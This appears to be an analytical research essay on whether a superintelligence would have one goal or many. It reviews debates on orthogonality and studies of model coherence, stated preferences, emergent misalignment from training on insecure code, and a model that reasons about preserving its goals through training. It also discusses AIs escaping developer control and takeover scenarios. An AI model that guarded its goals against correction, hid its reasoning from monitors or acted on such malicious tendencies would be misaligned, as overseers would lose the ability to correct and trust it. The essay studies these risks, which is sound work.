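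An AI that guards its goals would try to prevent all this, since it would regard a copy with different goals as a rival. It could settle the difficult cases before sending out copies, forbid the copies to revise their goals, or have them check on one another. These precautions might slow it down, but a delay of a few thousand years would matter much less to it than losing a galaxy to a rival. Large differences between copies therefore seem most likely if the AI has to expand in a hurry or isn't good at protecting its goals.

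### One AI or several

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* predicts that even a lone superintelligence would break up into competing AIs. Those that spent nothing on an assigned goal, such as making paperclips, would get better at surviving and displace the rest. The essay compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since the slightest disturbance will eventually knock the pencil over. But natural selection needs differences that pass from one generation to the next, so it would have nothing to act on if the AI's copies kept their goals intact.

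Readers of Yudkowsky's 2009 essay on the fragility of value thought the outcome would depend a lot on whether one AI gained control. One agreed that an AI relentlessly pursuing a carelessly chosen goal would probably produce a dull universe. But he thought an AI could be that relentless only if it gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else, because otherwise it would have to keep responding to competitors. Another expected more of our present values to survive in a future without a single dominant AI. A third imagined paperclip maximizers arising in different galaxies with slightly different ideas of what a paperclip is, and thought such a future might be quite interesting.

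Having several AIs makes several goals more likely, at least for a while. Competition could still make the AIs more alike, if only those that put growth and defence first survived. One reader observed that most simple living things already resemble paperclip maximizers, except that they make copies of themselves. The AIs might also decide that fighting was wasteful and make a deal, such as dividing up space or building a joint successor with a weighted sum of their goals. Independent AIs have far more to bargain with than drives inside one mind do, because they have separate resources and can threaten to fight.

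### A dispute over thin goals

In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published on LessWrong on 30 April 2026, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't make a mind benevolent. But lumpenspace argues that we shouldn't expect an AI that reflects on itself and keeps improving to stay devoted to a "semantically thin" goal, such as making paperclips, that it happened to pick up in training.

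The essay mainly argues that an AI with a thin goal, such as making paperclips, would lose in competition with an AI that wanted greater intelligence for its own sake. To keep its goal, the first AI would have to work out what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changed. It would also have to keep treating the goal as final after learning that it was an accident of training, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more capable. The other AI wouldn't have to spend this effort. The essay borrows from the philosopher Nick Land the idea that useful drives, like the drive for intelligence, eventually become ends in themselves.

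Some LessWrong users replied that the essay attacked a view nobody held. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Even the strong form in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, that building an agent to pursue a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, isn't a claim about which goals will win a competition. The critics agreed that competition favours some goals over others, and they already knew that goals can change when an agent's concepts do. They were right about what the thesis means, but the essay's prediction about which AIs will exist still deserves an answer.

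The strongest objection, which the essay itself raises, is that an AI with a thin goal may have to win only once, because after that it would have no competitors. Lumpenspace answers that a ruler of the galaxy would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for surprises, and so would still need to get smarter. In the discussion he compared such a ruler to the British Empire, which was very inventive at its height and then declined.

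However, an AI can need intelligence without wanting it for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer with no rivals could spend a billion years on research and start making paperclips only when more research would no longer increase the number it could make. The essay acknowledges that an AI can pursue knowledge purely as a means, but questions whether its motives would stay that way through so much change. A commenter suggested that if the part of the AI that scores outcomes stayed simple while the rest became more intelligent, the rest might develop drives of its own and learn to work around the scoring part, much as humans have worked around what evolution selected for.

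That could happen, but an AI able to redesign itself could notice the danger and prevent it. Lumpenspace says he would change his mind if self-modifying AIs turned out to protect whatever goals they inherited, or if AIs with rigid goals regularly beat those that sought intelligence. He also concedes that his view is "much less comforting" if one AI locks in a thin goal before competition has any effect.

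If he is right, an AI that began with many drives would come to care mostly about becoming more intelligent. One of his critics pointed out that it could still pursue that goal in endlessly different ways, just as mathematicians can develop endlessly different kinds of mathematics.

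## What current AI models show about unified and mixed motives

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence yet, but researchers have run many experiments on language models. One group found that models' mistakes get less consistent as their work gets longer, while another found that models' preferences get more consistent as the models get bigger. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the experiments measure different properties of "one goal".

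### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

An AI could go wrong by steadily pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend, as the paperclip maximizer does. It could also be a "hot mess", whose actions don't serve any goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which kind of failure is more common. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts,

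error = bias² + variance

where bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias. The researchers call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence", and it runs from 0 to 1.

Their coding tasks show what the number means. Each task comes with a set of automatic tests, which the model's program passes or fails. If the model passes a particular test in a fraction p of its attempts, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so

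error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

With several tests, the score depends on how a model's failures are spread across them. A model that always passes one of two tests and always fails the other scores 0. A model that passes each test half the time scores 0.5, even though it fails just as often.

The group tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 500 bugs to fix in real software, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would mind being shut down. On all of these, the models made less consistent errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

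Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into halves with longer and shorter reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

Model size had a less clear effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

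In a separate experiment, the group trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The networks then took 2,048 steps on their own from thousands of starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point on average, but the scatter of their end points shrank more slowly with size than their average error. The researchers concluded that the networks learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably.

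"The Hot Mess of AI" suggests that advanced AIs will cause something like industrial accidents more often than they will consistently pursue a wrong goal. A blog post about the paper gives the hypothetical example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

### Objections and a reply

Readers on LessWrong criticised the paper heavily, starting with its use of the word "incoherence". The paper's incoherence score measures only how much of an AI's error comes from variance rather than bias, whereas the word suggests muddled thinking. An AI with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost totally incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong, and a broken program that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

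Varied behaviour can also serve a single goal. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses moves at random but always wants to win. In the bowl experiment, a small network that stops in the wrong place does so because it isn't very good at moving downhill, not because it has a different goal.

Some readers thought the main result was trivial, because harder work produces more mistakes and there is no reason to expect those mistakes to be systematic. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question partly answers this objection. Another reader raised a possibility that the experiment doesn't rule out. A short argument might be able to support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long argument could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more no matter who made them, and the result would reflect the questions rather than the models.

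Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for sloppy writing in the blog post and revised it. He accepted that the broken program counts as coherent, but defended the paper's main claim that if an AI's errors are mostly variance, any bad goal it pursues will probably differ between copies and from day to day. He considers this much safer than a bad goal that stays the same. When critics argued that companies are working hard to make AIs coherent over long tasks, he replied that companies are working to reduce total error, which doesn't determine what kind of error will remain. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligence.

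The measure could in principle detect a competent agent with the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. Because it failed the same way every time, the measure would count nearly all of its error as bias.

But a task can reveal a wrong goal only if that goal would change the model's answer. A science question is unlikely to do this, since a deceptive AI would answer it correctly. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that on their tasks the models' training objective was essentially the intended one. Where the two objectives differ, they worry that the resulting bias could come to dominate as all other errors shrink. A superintelligence that had learned to make smiling faces when its makers wanted happiness would be an example.

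A capable AI could also remove much of its own variance. When the researchers averaged the answers from several attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. If variance made up 80 per cent of an AI's error, averaging 32 attempts would reduce it to about 11 per cent of the remaining error. The researchers point out that an AI acting in the world usually can't undo an action and try again. But it could compare 32 plans before acting on any of them, and the comparison wouldn't remove a wrong goal that all the plans shared.

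A model that behaves inconsistently may still have a stable goal. One LessWrong user who works with coding agents thinks many of these failures happen because the agent loses track of an instruction it read early in a long job. He suggested repeating the instruction just before the point where the agent went wrong. If the mistake disappears, the agent had the right goal all along.

The paper also builds on a small survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023, in which the confusion about "one goal" is easy to see. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. But the people ranking coherence were asked to consider both whether an entity seems to be optimizing a single fixed utility function and whether it undermines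 itself. A company that skilfully pursued fifty unrelated aims would probably seem incoherent by the first test and coherent by the second. The survey may therefore have found only that more intelligent entities tend to have more goals.

### Longer and longer tasks

AI models are completing longer tasks, which they shouldn't be able to do if they lost coherence over long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated it at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

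Suppose that a model is equally likely to ruin its work in each hour's worth of a task. A model with a one-hour horizon then has a 50 per cent chance of ruining it in each hour, while a model with a 27-hour horizon has only about a 2.5 per cent chance, since 0.975 to the power of 27 is roughly a half. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also found that a systematic error in the human times could move the exact horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

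These findings are compatible with Hägele and colleagues' results. Suppose an older model fails 50 tasks in 100, 25 because of bias and 25 because of variance, and a newer one fails 10, 2 because of bias and 8 because of variance. The newer model is far more reliable, but its remaining errors are less consistent. The findings still make the picture of a distracted AI less comforting, because an AI that rarely gets distracted could do a great deal between distractions.

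The time horizon measures whether a model can keep working towards the same thing for a long time. That is part of having the same goal across contexts, but here somebody else assigned the goal, and people can work steadily for a week on a project they don't care about. The models are also weaker where success is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Taking over the world would involve a lot of judgment that is hard to check, so long horizons on coding tasks are only partial evidence that a model could keep to such an ambitious plan.

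### Do models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals more directly by asking 23 language models what they would prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the models two descriptions at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B".

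Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers assumed that the value a model puts on an event fluctuates around an average. On this assumption, the chance that it picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where μ is an event's average value, σ is the size of the fluctuations, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x is worth one point more than y on average, and each σ² is a half, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers chose the values that best matched each model's answers and then checked how well they predicted other answers.

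The predictions got better as the models got larger. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, became rare. The largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent of sets of three events, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. When researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they valued most over 60 per cent of the time.

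All of this is evidence that the models make consistent trade-offs, but not that they want only one thing. If these preferences are real, the larger models seem more like Yudkowsky's AI with a hundred wants than the paperclip maximizer, because they rank 500 very different events.

The preferences may not be entirely real, though. A model told to answer "A" or "B" can't answer that it has no view. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would be recorded as perfectly indifferent between the options in every pair, rather than as ignoring the question. This is a reasonable way to remove a bias towards one position, but it also hides some inconsistency. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the cultural preferences of leading models and found that these preferences changed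 a great deal with the format of the question, and that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues was a poor guide to its agreement on others.

These results are more compatible than they seem. Mazeika and colleagues look for a pattern in a model's average answers, while Hägele and colleagues measure how far single answers stray from the average. A model could have an orderly ranking on average but act on it erratically, which would make σ large. A ranking that holds for one kind of question also may not hold for another, as someone who expects values to vary with context would predict.

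*Utility Engineering* contains a hint of goals that change over time. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a "hyperbolic" curve, as human answers often do. An agent that discounts like this may value money that is t months away at, say, 1/(1 + 0.2t) of its face value. It would rather have $1,000 today than $1,100 next month, because the $1,100 is worth only about $917 to it. But it would rather have $1,100 in 61 months than $1,000 in 60, since these are worth about $83 and $77. If it applies the same curve again after 60 months, it will change its mind and take the $1,000. The agent's answers are consistent at any one time, but its goals change from one month to the next.

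I would put more weight on these findings if the models had been choosing things they could get.

A language model gives up nothing when it says it would like a parrot. A superintelligence would reveal its trade-offs in how it used matter and energy, and nobody knows how closely those trade-offs would match the preferences that language models state.

### How far a trained motive spreads

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can change its behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. If training produced a separate drive for each situation, as shard theory suggests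 it might, the training on code should have left these answers unchanged.

In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model didn't turn malicious. So the original training seems to have changed something like the model's general attitude to users, not only how it writes code.

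Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. The researchers then took the pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original model and added it to the retrained one, which reduced misaligned answers to between 20 and 25 per cent, depending on the method. A pattern from before the training still worked afterwards, which suggests that the training had shifted the model along an existing dimension of its character rather than building a new one.

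This fits the training rule described earlier. If the same parts of a network help produce both financial advice and opinions about humanity, training on one will change the other. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow training. The changes on the training questions overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions.

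The researchers also found that the misalignment was uneven across questions, and that the model's internal activity before the training could help predict how it would answer afterwards. Llama, too, still gave acceptable answers most of the time. The corrupted models have a general tendency that is stronger in some situations than in others, rather than one malicious goal that they pursue everywhere. This falls somewhere between a single motive and a collection of separate ones.

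Good behaviour can spread as well, though whether it does seems to depend on how developers teach it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the score on that test but made no difference on separate audits.

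The successes may not be typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He leads the team at Anthropic that studies what happens inside its models, so his judgment is well informed, but it summarises experience rather than reporting a measurement.

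These experiments all examine whether a model has the same goals across contexts. Together, they suggest that a model's motives can affect one another, since training on a few thousand examples of bad code can change what it says about humanity. But not everything a model learns becomes part of one unified character. This leaves open how many goals a superintelligence would have, but makes the number harder to predict from the number of tasks it was trained on. A hundred tasks could strengthen a few broad tendencies or leave behind a hundred narrow habits, depending on how much of the network the tasks share.

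### Models that consider their own training

An AI with mixed motives might still try to preserve them, and there are early signs of models reasoning this way. In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later versions of itself. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could protect bad goals.

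Mazeika and colleagues asked models how they valued futures in which the models' own ranking of two events had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers stress that these stated preferences don't mean the models actually resist being changed.

Both findings bear on whether goals stay fixed, but they only slightly support Ngo's worry that an AI would guard its goals instead of letting them become simpler. GLM-5.3 reasoned about preserving a goal only occasionally, and such reasoning doesn't show that it could plan to do so successfully. It will also get harder to tell how common this reasoning is. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers who read only the written reasoning will miss more of what leads to a decision.

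### Different systems, similar output

Current models produce surprisingly uniform output despite their varied training data. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer and studied the responses of more than 70 language models. In one test, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Models from different companies often produced similar ideas, and sometimes the same phrases.

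Their preferences seem to be converging too. Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable two models were, the more alike their rankings of the 500 events tended to be. They suspect this is because companies train their models on much of the same text.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a May 2025 report on the models' safety and behaviour, describes tests in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other about whatever they liked. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, they soon turned to the nature of consciousness. Many conversations then moved on to expressions of gratitude, spiritual phrases in Sanskrit and emoji, and ended in near silence. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it hadn't trained for it on purpose. The pattern also appeared in about 13 per cent of longer tests in which the models had specific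 tasks, some of them harmful.

A small bias could produce this even if neither copy had bliss as a goal. Each copy responds to the other's messages, so if every reply is slightly warmer and more mystical than the one before, the effect compounds. If a faint tendency grew by 10 per cent with each message, it would be about seventeen times as strong after 30 messages.

These experiments measure how uniform a system's output is, not any of the five properties of its goals. A model can compare time to a river without wanting more rivers. Training and the way models choose words both favour likely answers, but a superintelligence designing a galaxy wouldn't have to choose what to make that way. The similarity of today's chatbots' output is therefore weak evidence that such an AI would build the same thing repeatedly. It is better evidence against the assumption that a mind shaped by varied data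 must produce varied results.

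## How an AI with many goals would divide the universe among them

Suppose a superintelligence's drives have merged into a weighted sum, rather than continuing to bargain, and it has a fixed amount of matter to use. It will divide the matter in whatever way gives the highest total. How many kinds of thing it makes then depends less on how many goals are in the sum than on how quickly the value from each goal levels off as more matter goes to it.

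### Paperclips, staples and clocks

Suppose the AI that gets 2 points per paperclip, 3 per staple and 1,000 per giant clock has no other goals, and that a paperclip or a staple takes one unit of matter while a clock takes 600. Suppose also that the points per item stay the same no matter how many the AI makes, as in Yudkowsky's definition of the paperclip maximizer.

A unit of matter is then worth 2 points as a paperclip, 3 as a staple and about 1.67 as part of a clock, which takes 600 units and earns 1,000 points. The AI therefore turns everything into staples. It would lose 1 point by moving one unit from staples to paperclips, and 800 points by moving 600 units from staples to a clock.

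The AI does want clocks, and would trade 300 staples for a finished one. It builds none because staples yield more points per unit of matter. If a new design required fewer than 333 units of matter per clock, the AI would build nothing but clocks. Adding a hundred more terms would make no difference unless one of them yielded more than 3 points per unit.

Now suppose that each extra item is worth less than the one before, because the AI scores the square root of each count:

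U = 2√P + 3√S + 1,000√C

where P, S and C are the numbers of paperclips, staples and clocks. At the best division, the last unit of matter must add the same amount to the score wherever the AI spends it. Otherwise the AI could do better by moving some matter from one product to another. If a product has weight w and costs k units per item, spending x units on it makes x/k items, which score w√(x/k). One more unit adds

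w / (2√(kx))

and this comes out equal for every product only if x is proportional to w²/k. That ratio is 4 for paperclips, 9 for staples and about 1,667 for clocks, so clocks get 99.2 per cent of the matter.

With logarithms instead of square roots, spending x on a goal scores w·log(x/k), and one more unit of spending adds w/x. The cost k no longer affects the division, because log(x/k) is log x minus a constant that the AI can't change. The AI therefore spends in proportion to the weights, which are 2, 3 and 1,000. The table also includes a gentler curve, in which the score is proportional to the count raised to the power 0.9.

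| Score for n items | Paperclips | Staples | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| w × n | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| w × n⁰·⁹ | 0.6% | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| w × √n | 0.2% | 0.5% | 99.2% |
| w × log n | 0.2% | 0.3% | 99.5% |

Diminishing returns lead the AI to put some resources into every product, but here the universe still ends up made almost entirely of one thing because the weights are so unequal. If the AI instead had a hundred goals of equal weight, and each product took the same resources to make, it would give each goal 1 per cent under either the square root or the logarithm. An even spread therefore requires goals of similar strength as well as diminishing returns, and nobody has a good reason to expect training to produce similar strengths.

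It also needs the goals to level off at similar rates, because otherwise the goal that levels off most slowly gets almost everything as the budget grows. Suppose an AI weights two goals equally, and scores one by the square root of the resources it gets and the other by the logarithm. If the square-root goal gets x units, the best division gives the logarithmic goal 2√x. Out of 100 units, that is about 18. Out of 10²⁰ units, it is about 20 billion, or one part in five billion.

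### How much diminishing returns help

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) works through a similar problem. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, and AI researchers say an AI "Goodharts" when it pushes a measure to an extreme and neglects what the measure was for. Armstrong's robot doesn't know which of two rewards its makers intended. One gives a point for each turn the robot spends on a left-hand square, and the other for each turn on a right-hand square. The robot thinks the left-hand reward is 50.1 per cent likely to be the intended one, so it goes left and stays there for ever.

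The weights in this example are probabilities instead of strengths of desire, but the arithmetic is the same as for two goals with constant returns. Armstrong adds that the policy is less unfair than it looks. Someone who wants the robot on the right-hand square, but doesn't yet know which square will turn out likelier, would prefer the robot to commit to the likelier one than to walk back and forth, because walking wastes turns.

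He then made the returns diminish very slightly, so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there earns 1/(log n + 1). He found that with this change, a robot that discounts later rewards returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither probability is zero.

This compromise can still give the goals very unequal shares. Suppose the left square is twice as likely as the right, and ignore the time spent walking. To keep the two expected rewards equal, a robot that has spent n turns on the right must have spent about 2.7n² turns on the left. After 10²⁰ turns, it has spent only about six billion on the right. The robot never abandons the weaker goal, but that goal's share of the turns shrinks towards zero.

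A reader of Armstrong's post worried that if the AI is unsure how fast returns diminish and averages over the possibilities, those in which returns diminish slowest will probably dominate the average. Armstrong suggested rescaling the reward functions to prevent this. Engineers could do that with an AI whose goals they control, but a misaligned superintelligence would have no reason to rescale its own reward functions.

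He also considered a compromise square, which earns 0.7 points under one reward and 0.5 under the other. The robot goes there and stays, since it expects about 0.6 points a turn instead of 0.5. An AI with several goals might find similar compromises. If some bent piece of wire counted as 0.7 of a paperclip and 0.6 of a staple, it would score 3.2 points, more than a staple. The AI would then fill the universe with only that wire, which would serve both goals.

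### One goal that never has enough

Some goals can be fully satisfied. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of oxygen. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but nobody with enough air to breathe keeps stockpiling canisters. The page points out that if you add a wish that can't be satisfied to one that can, the two together can't be satisfied either.

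Suppose an AI has a hundred goals. It can completely satisfy ninety-nine of them with a million units of matter each, and it cares enough about them to do so first. The last goal is to make staples, and the AI values each additional staple as much as the one before. If the AI has 10²⁰ units of matter, it uses 99 million of them, about a trillionth of the total, on the first ninety-nine goals and turns the rest into staples.

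With a budget of a hundred million units, the same AI would instead spend 99 per cent of its matter on the ninety-nine goals and 1 per cent on staples. Anyone who watched it at that stage would think it had many goals and that staples were a minor one. If its budget then grew a trillionfold, it would behave almost exactly like an AI that wanted only staples, even though its goals had not changed. A superintelligence's behaviour while it is short of resources may therefore be a poor guide to what it would do with a galaxy.

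Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI with more goals is harder to satisfy, because each extra goal might be insatiable. If each goal had an independent 5 per cent chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one insatiable goal would be 5 per cent for an AI with one goal and 99.4 per cent for an AI with a hundred. But the goals might not be independent. Hunger, thirst and the wish to be warm all level off largely because a body needs only so much of anything, and goals that came out of the same training could share a limit too. The inference holds as a tendency, but the real chance for an AI with a hundred goals could be a good deal lower than 99.4 per cent.

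It also matters that a limited score isn't the same as a satisfied goal. Take the rule

n / (n + 1,000,000)

for n staples. The score never reaches 1, but it never stops rising either. At a million staples it is a half, and at a trillion it is 0.999999. An AI with this goal would care very little about the next staple, but it would still make it if it had nothing better to do with the wire.

### When every goal has a limit

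Even if an AI could reach the top score on every one of its goals with a few solar systems' worth of matter, it might still take more, because it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the example of a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could use spare energy to make extra sure the car was red, and to build defences in case anybody tried to paint it blue. Bostrom made the same point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips. The AI can always give some small probability to having miscounted or having false memories, so it keeps checking and building machines to check with.

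Humans mostly don't behave like this, partly because they want several things, and checking that they have achieved one takes time away from the others. Having many goals could restrain an AI in the same way while some of those goals remained unmet. The restraint would disappear once the AI had met them all, because it would then have no better use for spare matter than checking.

Checking also has risks. Suppose an AI's goal is to make ten million paperclips every year. After several thousand recounts, the chance that this year's total is wrong is tiny. Taking the Earth apart to build a better counting machine could cause an accident or provoke humans into fighting back, and either might interrupt next year's production. The AI could well decide to leave the Earth alone. A limit on the amount is much safer when combined with a deadline. If an AI wants to deliver a carton of milk within ten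 minutes, nothing it does after that can affect whether it succeeded.

The page gives further reasons for pessimism. An AI that needs only a few solar systems still starts out on Earth, and it may use up the Earth because that is the nearest supply. It may also see humans as a threat, since people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival. The worry about a rival is more convincing, because it gives even an easily satisfied AI a reason to act against us early. That reason weakens once the AI is secure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI would have to give up a little to leave us alone, but that wouldn't be true of an AI that had everything it wanted and no fear of losing it.

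Limited goals are good news in AIs that people still control. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an unintended want that takes little to satisfy is not dangerous in itself. It compares such wants to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but nearly anybody would steal if they had no other way to eat. An AI's want becomes dangerous when the best way to satisfy it is to escape the developers' control, and the developers can remove that danger by giving the AI what it wants.

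### Why each share would be tiled

An AI that divides matter among paperclips, staples and clocks would make all its clocks alike if its score for clocks depended only on how many there were. It would look for the design that uses the least matter per clock, and the best design for one clock is also the best for the next. Diminishing returns would make it build fewer clocks, but wouldn't give it a reason to vary them.

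The clocks would probably also be as small as the rule allowed. Yudkowsky compares this to people buying cookies that cost a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars, even when they only want to enjoy themselves, because they want money left for more fun. The effect would be far larger for an AI that could build with single atoms. A gram of iron, roughly the weight of a paperclip, contains about 10²² atoms. If a clip-shaped cluster of a thousand atoms counted as a paperclip, the AI could make ten billion billion of them from one ordinary clip.

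How small the items get depends on exactly what counts as one. If a paperclip has to hold sheets of paper together, the AI can't shrink it to a thousand atoms. The original rule gives a point for each second that a clip lasts, so the AI would also have to consider whether tiny clips fall apart sooner. They would have to be very fragile for larger clips to score better. A clip that uses a millionth as much material and lasts a tenth as long still scores 100,000 times as much per gram.

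More generally, small objects are better whenever doubling the matter in an object less than doubles its score. An AI that got a point per gram of paperclip wouldn't care how big each paperclip was. An AI that scored each object by the square of its mass would build one enormous object, because 10²⁰ units of matter would earn 10²⁰ points as separate one-unit objects but 10⁴⁰ points as a single object. A goal such as having the tallest possible tower would also favor one large structure. Building one large structure isn't tiling in the usual sense, although the inside of the tower could be as repetitive as a crystal.

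Some goals need several things together. Suppose an AI wants complete desk sets, each with one paperclip, one staple and one clock, and places no value on the separate parts. It will make equal numbers of all three, however many resources each one takes. A logarithmic score has a milder form of this property, since it falls without limit as the amount of any one thing approaches zero. But the desk sets would all be identical, so the AI would still be tiling, with a larger tile. The tile could in principle be very elaborate. If an AI wanted working cities, each might need a million different kinds of parts and still be an exact copy of the others.

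Only a goal of variety itself, such as making as many kinds of thing as possible, would break this pattern. That is one specific goal, like making clocks, and an AI could have many other goals without having it.

What the AI made would also vary somewhat by region. In a region with little metal, a paperclip or a staple might take two units of matter, including what the AI uses to find the metal, while a clock could be carved out of ice with the usual 600. Even with constant returns, the AI would make clocks there, since they would earn 1.67 points per unit against 1.5 for staples. The universe would then be a patchwork, with each region filled with whatever earned the most points per unit of matter there. The AI would also need mines, power stations and probes, at least until it had finished building.

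### Things that no goal mentions

An AI's goals will leave out nearly everything in the world, and the arithmetic also determines how it treats those things. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a human who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Raising any feature uses up shared resources, and each feature has a lowest possible level. They prove that if the robot reaches a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its lowest level. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

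Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The value of the outcome is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and quality with some effort, so they tell the system to maximize those two.

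Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and quality equally at the expense of the other two, the total climbs to 20, when all four stand at 5. Anyone who judged the system at that point would think it a success. The total then falls and, if no level can go below zero, ends at about 14.1, with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero.

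Adding diversity to the designers' list would have helped in this example, and the total would have ended at about 17.3. But in general, the remaining omission can do unlimited harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition, roughly that the world becomes either impossible or bad when pushed far enough in any direction. When that holds and some missing feature can fall far enough, maximizing any incomplete objective will eventually bring the human's utility below any given level.

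Diminishing returns usually make the condition hold, though here they are in the human's utility, not the AI's. The first exchange of well-being for revenue may be worth making. As revenue rises, each further bit of it is worth less to the human, while the well-being given up for it is worth at least as much as before, yet the robot keeps making the exchange. Diminishing returns in an AI's own goals make it spread its resources over more of the things it wants, but its neglect of everything else does us more harm when our utility has diminishing returns.

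The model leaves out cases where one feature supports another. A farmer who cares only about wheat still has to keep the soil fertile. Similarly, an AI might preserve things it didn't value because they were useful, but only until it found a more efficient substitute. The model also favors a good outcome by assuming that everything on the robot's list is something the human wants. An AI that wanted staples and clocks would have nothing we care about on its list.

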